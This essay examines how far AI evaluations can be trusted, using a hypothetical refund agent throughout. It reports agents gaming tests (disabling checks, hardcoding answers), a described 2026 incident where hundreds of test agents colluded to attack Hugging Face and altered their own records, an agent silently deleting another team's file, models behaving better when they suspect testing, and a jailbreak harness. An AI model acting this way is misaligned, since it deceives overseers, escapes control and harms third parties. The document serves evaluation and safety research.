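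Even after an AI reviewer had publicly rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems. The agents in these experiments could see a shared record of one another's work, so the results apply best to products with that kind of record. For those products, a low cheating rate in single-agent tests is poor evidence of how a team will behave.

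### Agents that cheat

Developers often train agents by rewarding work that passes an automatic check, which also rewards any shortcut that passes the check without doing the task. CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have seen coding agents take such shortcuts in training, for example by writing the expected answers directly into a program instead of making it work.

In CAISI's 2025 transcripts, successful cheating was fairly rare, though attempts were much more common. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 software-repair tasks by cheating. In one case, it was supposed to fix a fault that triggered a built-in check, but it switched off the check instead.

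A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found far more cheating. It gave 22 leading models 23 hacking tasks and audited every transcript. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. One model's reported score was about five times its score without cheating. The models and tasks differed from CAISI's, so the two studies don't establish that cheating has become more common, but they do show that a tester can't assume a low cheating rate from an earlier audit still applies.

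Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and four cheated more after being warned. Each model made only 23 attempts with each set of instructions, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

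The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports similar behaviour in its own hacking tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it had checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal. When AISI asked models about what they had done, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check.

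Hacking tests may provoke more cheating than ordinary work does, since they ask an agent to break into systems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on everyday tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the high end of the range, cheated in 62.8%.

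In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A company that checked only the amount of free space would have counted the task as a success.

The wide range is useful to buyers because it suggests that capable agents don't have to cheat often. But each model's figure is an average over scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If that one scenario resembled the shop's refund work, the shop would have a serious problem with a model near the top of the ranking.

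### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a particular security flaw to obtain a secret string. Some agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. Stealing the answers seemed to matter less. Many agents recognised that the attack was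 unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents.

The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They believed it would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the string, but it didn't. Because of this belief, agents looked for ways to change the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, agents had succeeded in altering the record, but only in small ways.

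The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They studied agents that had used the message channel, not a random sample of the agents being tested, so their percentages don't describe agents in general. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators wrote that they had noted any redaction important to their conclusions.

The incident combined several faults that testers usually treat separately. The impossible tasks were a fault in the test and gave agents a reason to cheat. Agents designed to work alone then became a group, and Vaid's later experiments suggest how quickly bad behaviour can spread in a group. AISI had a smaller version of the same problem. It misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the agent tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside, but AISI's security held and nothing leaked.

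Customers also ask for impossible things, such as a refund to a card that no longer exists or delivery on a date that has already passed. The shop should include such requests in its tests, and the graders should pass an agent that explains why it can't help. These tests need a secure environment, because an agent that looks for a workaround may find one that reaches real systems.

### Models that recognise a test

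Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Test cases often contain clues, such as a customer called Test User or a story that is too neat. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that have done so. To test whether this suspicion changes behavior, which the remarks alone can't show, researchers working with OpenAI edited the reasoning of its o3 model and measured the effect on covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

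This is fairly strong evidence that o3's suspicions affected its behaviour, because the researchers changed the reasoning and kept the situation the same. It doesn't show that every safety score is wrong by a factor of two, because the scenarios were designed to tempt the model and editing its reasoning may have had other effects.

A model can also recognise a test without writing about it. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, the model's written reasoning mentioned a test 0.8% of the time, but measurements of its internal activity indicated unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. A later method, which translates internal activity into text, found signs of awareness 16% of the time in a model that never mentioned a test. A tester who reads only the written reasoning will therefore miss much of this awareness. Because the methods differ, the figures don't show how fast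 awareness is growing.

Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and in an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased, as they had in o3. Apollo argues that evaluators should now assume that awareness is always present and affects any test based only on a model's outputs. That is a sensible precaution for tests of deception, where the model's behaviour may depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. It matters less for a test of whether the refund agent can read a receipt, since knowing about the test doesn't help a model that lacks the ability.

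A model that can detect when it is being tested could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge. The low score would then be falsely reassuring.

### Reading the transcripts

Reading transcripts is the easiest remedy for many of these faults and the one with the strongest evidence. Anthropic doesn't accept a score until someone has looked into the test and read some of its transcripts. In Kouremetis's audit, many passes turned out to be cheats, which looked the same as genuine passes in the totals.

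AISI uses a language model to find suspicious transcripts and also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. It also says this checking slows down its work. AISI cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of how cheating can spoil results entirely.

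Transcripts can reveal a broken grader, an answer that leaked during the test, or an agent that cheated. They are much less useful for detecting contamination in training, because a memorised answer can look just like one the model worked out. They also won't show that a set of 200 flawless refund conversations leaves out half of what customers ask. After the July incident, testers should store their records where the agent can't reach them.

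### Building tests from real traffic

Tests based on real conversations are closer to real use. They include requests that nobody at the shop would have invented, and they probably contain fewer signs that they are tests. The shop can base its main score on a random sample of last month's conversations, and add difficult cases separately so that they don't distort that score.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. The failures OpenAI found during internal use of its long-running model show that test writers overlook some of what happens in real use, but not how well tests built from those failures predict later ones. Tabassi and colleagues list this kind of prediction among the questions that still need research.

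The shop can check whether its test results carry over to real use. Suppose it has released six versions of the agent and kept their test scores. It can compare the scores with what happened after each release, such as how many customers wrote again about the same order and how many refunds staff had to correct. If the versions with better scores didn't do better with customers, the test needs work, however realistic its conversations look. Six versions are too few for a precise answer, and the mix of customers changes from month to month, but the shop shouldn't base a release decision on a test whose scores have never predicted how a version does with customers.

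Old conversations also have limits as tests. The customer in a real transcript was replying to the old agent, so if a new agent asks a different question, a simulated customer has to answer it. They also contain nothing about a product the shop starts selling next week. A small pilot with real customers deals with both problems, but it exposes some of those customers to mistakes.

### Looking inside the model

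Access to a model's internal activity helps mainly with evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Testers can look for internal signs of that recognition, suppress them and rerun the test. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as the developer's own staff, which would require broader access than most evaluators' agreements allow.

Results from Mythos Preview show that measuring a model's internal activity can reveal things that its written reasoning doesn't. But this measurement is itself a test, and somebody has to show that it detects awareness of being tested and not, for example, unusual or artificial text. Suppressing that awareness may also change other parts of the model's behaviour, so the score with awareness suppressed isn't necessarily the true one. If it is close to the original score, the tester can be somewhat more confident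 in both, but if they differ, the original score shouldn't count for much as evidence of good behaviour.

The shop can't do any of this with a rented model, but it can make its tests more realistic and ask the supplier whether suppressing the model's awareness of being tested changed its safety results.

### Reviewing how a model was trained

A finished model may no longer show something that was visible earlier. In Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), the concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own while hiding them from its developer. If the model learns to hide this well during training, tests of the final version may find nothing. Apollo proposes that outsiders review the training too, in up to three ways:

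- Testing intermediate versions of the model, in case bad behaviour appears and then disappears from view.
- Inspecting the training data and rewards, to see whether the training paid the model for cheating.
- Reviewing the developer's decisions, especially what it changed after noticing a problem.

A developer who finds alarming reasoning in a model might train it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be reasonable, but after twenty such corrections, the developer may have taught the model to write harmless-looking reasoning without removing the cause of the alarming reasoning.

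Apollo, which plans to offer these reviews, says it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet seen the kind of competent, hidden scheming it has in mind. The case for the reviews therefore has no results to support it yet. But they could still be worthwhile, since a reward that encourages agents to cheat is a problem whether or not any agent is scheming. They can also run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release.

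According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine incidents like the one in July to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's current work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run may give some idea of how much an outsider can learn this way.

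A training review can't fix a faulty grader or show whether the shop's test customers resemble real ones. For most companies that build on someone else's model, these problems are more urgent, and they can start on both by reading their existing transcripts.

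## When is a passed evaluation evidence of safety?

Suppose the shop has repaired its graders, read its transcripts and kept its test cases out of the agent's prompt. It then tests the agent on 300 attempted frauds, and the agent never sends money to a stranger. A single such payment would have proved that the agent can make this mistake, but 300 passes don't rule it out. To conclude that the agent is safe to release, the shop has to assume several things it hasn't tested.

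Tests of dangerous abilities have the same asymmetry, except that here success is the bad news. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into at least some networks. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call such a result a lower bound on the model's abilities. They argue that testing can't supply an upper bound, because nobody can tell whether a better method would have revealed greater abilities.

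Even a lower bound on capability can be too high if the transcripts behind it include false successes. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

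### The missing premises

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out what testers assume when they infer that a model is safe because they couldn't get it to do something dangerous. For existing models, the assumptions concern the list of threats, the choice of tasks and the effort to draw out the model's abilities. The table adds two more, about what happens after the test:

| Premise | Refund agent | Test of hacking ability |
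|---|---|---|
| The testers listed the relevant harms | Paying a stranger, revealing an address, promising what the policy forbids | Every way the model could help an attacker or act as one |
| The tasks stand for those harms | An agent that resists the 300 frauds will resist real ones | A model that fails on practice targets would fail on real ones |
| The test drew out the full ability | The simulated fraudsters tried as hard as real ones will | The model had the best tools, enough computing power and enough attempts |
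| The released system is the tested one | The model, prompt, tools and refund limit are the same | Nobody retrains the model or builds better software around it |
| Use stays similar | Customers and fraudsters behave as they did in the test | Attackers find no new ways to use the model |

If all five premises are true, the shop can conclude from its 300 clean trials that payments to strangers will happen in less than about 1% of attempts. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If any premise is false, the agent may still be safe, but the test is not good evidence of it.

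### Listing the harms and choosing the tasks

Engineers who argue that a machine is safe normally list all its hazards before anyone uses it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, because new abilities and risks appear only through realistic testing. Some faults may appear only in real use, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that relies on outdated information. OpenAI released a sycophantic update for a similar reason, because it had not included sycophancy in its list of things to test before release.

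Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to defend the claim that they have listed every way people could misuse a model, provided the testers can find every route an attacker could find. This is hard when the attacker may be a government. They think a similar claim about a model acting on its own is much harder to defend, because the model may notice routes that no person has thought of.

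The refund agent is an easier case because it has only a handful of tools. The shop can list what each tool could do if misused, and that list is far shorter than one for an agent with an open internet connection. What the agent might write to customers is harder to list. Air Canada, for example, was held liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

A model's failure at a test task is evidence of safety only if the model would have to succeed at that task to cause the harm. For example, a model that can't exploit an unknown flaw in a server during a test might still break into a company's systems by guessing a password.

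The format of the questions can also hide an ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, required the models to find all the correct choices, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling of the easier version, so someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology than o1.

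### Drawing out the full ability

A model's score depends heavily on the software around it. In one early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of flaws called buffer overflows. Barnett and Thiergart report that when Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a different agent harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million in a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at that limit. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because an attack that works one time in fifty is still a threat if fifty attempts cost $20.

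How much of a model's ability testers have to bring out depends on the threat. For misuse, they need to bring out only as much as attackers could. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose these advantages if somebody steals the model. For a model that acts on its own, testers must get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have. Training a model on the dangerous task can bring out hidden skill, but only where people can supply examples, which they can't do for an attack that no human has invented.

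A model may also deliberately underperform on an evaluation. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it know that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove the relevant knowledge or block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of these trials, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

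Likewise, what the shop can conclude from a passed test depends on how skilled its simulated fraudsters are. Experts at the AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every type of malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout a conversation. If the shop's test consists of a colleague typing "please refund my friend" 300 times, passing it is no evidence that the system would withstand an attacker with that much skill.

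### What changes after the test

The shop's result applies to one version of the agent. A supplier's update, a new prompt or a higher refund limit can make the result obsolete. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that evaluators publish "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which readers should stop relying on a result. As Project Naptime shows, a result can also become obsolete without any change to the model, if somebody builds a better harness for it.

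Frontier developers often test a different system from the one they release. Testers learn little about a model's hacking skill if it refuses every hacking request, so they reduce its safeguards. A failure to hack is then stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill, but the test is also more dangerous. OpenAI later explained that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing. A list of harms should therefore include harm done during testing.

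Developers also use current evaluation results to decide whether they can safely train the next model. They look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find them. This further assumes that the precursor will appear first and that the gap will be long enough to test the model before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption, since both abilities might appear together.

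The way people use the product changes too. Fraudsters learn from failed attempts, and the shop may start selling phones, which attract more theft than kettles. No test before release can settle this premise, so the shop has to keep checking it.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. They would have development stop if the justification is inadequate. This rule would be severe, because they acknowledge that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions for models that act on their own. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the most advanced AI development. Publishing the assumptions would be worthwhile even without the automatic halt, because outsiders could see which ones to challenge.

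### Safety cases

A developer can rely less on these premises by adding other kinds of evidence. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "wrong refunds will cost less than $5,000 before a person notices", and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Aviation and nuclear power have long used this method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" but says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those fields, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

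Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments by type. Three of the types apply to the shop:

| Argument | Refund agent | What evals add | How the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot | The agent couldn't break into the payment system even with hacking tools | Failed attempts under strong testing | Someone gets more out of the model |
| It is prevented | The payment system rejects refunds above $100 and pays only to the card used for the order | Attacks on these controls | The controls have a fault, or there is a way around them |
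| It does not tend to | The agent refuses when a stranger asks for money | Its behaviour in realistic temptations | It behaves differently outside tests |

The claim that a model can't do something is most convincing when it follows from how the model works. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early text model whose design shows that it can't process audio. For other abilities, developers have to infer inability from evals. In 2024 they relied mainly on arguments that their models lacked dangerous abilities, but these stop being true as models improve. OpenAI can't argue that Astra lacks dangerous hacking skills when its own rating is Critical, so its case for releasing the model has to rest on safeguards and on how the model behaves.

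The shop's best argument is "It is prevented." A $100 limit on each refund in the payment system's code holds regardless of what the customer writes or which model the supplier sends, so the shop doesn't need to know everything the agent can do. If the payment system also stops after 50 refunds in an hour, the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 before a person has to review the refunds. An ordinary software test can check both limits. A frontier developer has a harder job, because its controls must hold against a model that may be very good at finding flaws in them.

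Of the claims made for a model's safety, the claim that it does not tend to do harm depends most on evals and gets the least support from them. Testers sometimes use honeypots, situations in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. Harmful behaviour in a honeypot reveals a problem, but a model that behaves well may have good dispositions or may have recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can show misalignment but never provide strong evidence of alignment.

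Monitoring and response plans are there in case all of these arguments fail. When isolation failed in OpenAI's September training run, the monitor worked, but stopping the run took hours. A safety case should therefore also include evidence of how fast people can respond, ideally from drills.

Developers can also make a weaker claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests limiting the claim to certain users or tasks, or comparing the system with an existing one. The shop might argue only that its agent pays strangers no more often than its human staff did, which it can check against old records. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on AI safety cases for focusing on release, and recommends covering the system's whole life, as established safety engineering does.

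A team may write its safety case to justify a decision it has already made. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes OpenAI's attempt to prevent this. Someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The dissent report is a good idea because it makes someone responsible for finding the false premise. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the procedure protects against carelessness better than against commercial pressure.

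### What a reader needs to know

Outsiders can judge a claim of safety only if the evaluators publish enough to check its premises. OpenAI asks evaluators to first state whether they are testing what a model can do at its best, how models compare, or whether safeguards withstand an attack. A comparison should give every model the same budget and the same harness or fixed set of harnesses, whereas a test of one model's full ability should use whatever suits that model. The report should describe the tasks, the exact system, the budget and the methods, and any checks for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance.

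*Audit Cards* asks for more information about the evaluators, including their background, how the developer chose and paid them, what access they had and who reviewed their work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also lists conflicts of interest, the purpose of the test, the method, the system's settings and the uncertainty in the results.

The Canadian guidance is most useful on what to withhold from evaluation reports. Full test questions can end up in training data, and a detailed account of a successful attack helps other attackers. The guidance suggests one version of a report for the public, a fuller one for trusted bodies such as governments, and one for the developer that includes the vulnerabilities. The British parliamentary committee wanted roughly the version for trusted bodies from Anthropic.

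Published reports have fallen well short of these lists. Staufer and colleagues scored how fully 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 covered each topic, on a scale from zero to two. The reports covered limitations (1.30 on average) and the scope of the evaluation (1.25) much more fully than the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) or how the evaluators were selected and paid (0.15).

Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve their reporting a good deal just by copying one another. For example, Google had compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models.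 When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last omission is probably the most serious, because unless a company states which score would have led it to call a model dangerous, a reader can't tell whether the test could have changed the decision. The comparison covers only reporting, so the tests themselves may have been better than the reports.

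Reports on ordinary benchmarks are no more complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases, which is a good reason not to rely on a single report.

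### Do evaluation regimes help?

David Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that trusting evals and ignoring them are both mistakes. Policymakers need to know what AI can do, and if they don't use imperfect evals, they often make policy without evidence. He thinks even a bad eval gives some information, especially to people who understand what it measured.

That argument is right when an eval finds a problem. Without evals, OpenAI would have had much less reason to strengthen its safeguards before releasing Astra. The argument is less convincing when a model passes, because someone who mistakes a pass for proof of safety may be less cautious than someone who knows nothing about the model. A poor eval can therefore leave a careless reader worse off than no eval. Manheim partly deals with this by asking for information about the test, context for the score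 and a clear plan for what to do with the result.

Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) holds that "evaluations alone are insufficient" and recommends several layers of protection, with tests throughout a system's life. It also recommends linking eval results to databases of later incidents, so that governments can drop evals and evaluators that prove ineffective. That link would help show whether a pass predicts anything. Few people would disagree that evals alone are insufficient, but this doesn't tell a company how much more it needs, and layers can share a weakness. If the shop's test judge and its live monitor run on the same model, they will probably misjudge the same conversations.

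Some critics who want governments to ban superintelligence think evaluation regimes do harm. They argue that outside evals are worth little unless the law requires companies to act on the results, and that the effort should go into getting such laws passed instead. As far as they know, no company has ever been forced to block, delay or restrict a model because of an outside eval. They also doubt, with some reason, that the evaluators are independent.

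That claim does not apply to all evals, since OpenAI's assessment of Astra led to its August pause. But OpenAI made that decision itself, so the pause is little evidence that outsiders can constrain a company.

Defenders of evals reply that lawmakers can't easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. Illinois's annual audits will need people who can audit a frontier model, and evaluators have spent years learning how. This seems a good answer to the charge that their work is useless without a law, but it doesn't address the charge that evals have drawn money and talent away from campaigning. Neither side has measured whether that has happened.

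The critics' better argument concerns the burden of proof. If a company may go ahead until somebody demonstrates a danger, the public has to prove that a model is harmful, although the company knows far more about it. Such a regime also treats a failure to find danger as proof of safety, an inference that needs all the extra premises. California's SB 53 is open to this objection because it doesn't require developers to prove to anyone that their models are safe.

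American drug companies, by contrast, have had to show since 1938 that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 that it works. They do this mostly with trials, so putting the burden of proof on them made good tests more important. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would do the same for AI. The critics are right to object to a rule that lets a release proceed when the evidence is weak, but a government could reverse that rule and keep the evals.

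A passed evaluation can also make people complacent. A minister who hears that a model can't yet help to build a weapon may come to treat that finding as permanent. It can be accurate in March and false by June because of a new model or just a better harness. Evaluators who report that a model lacks a dangerous ability should therefore give the finding an expiry date and list the changes that would invalidate it sooner.
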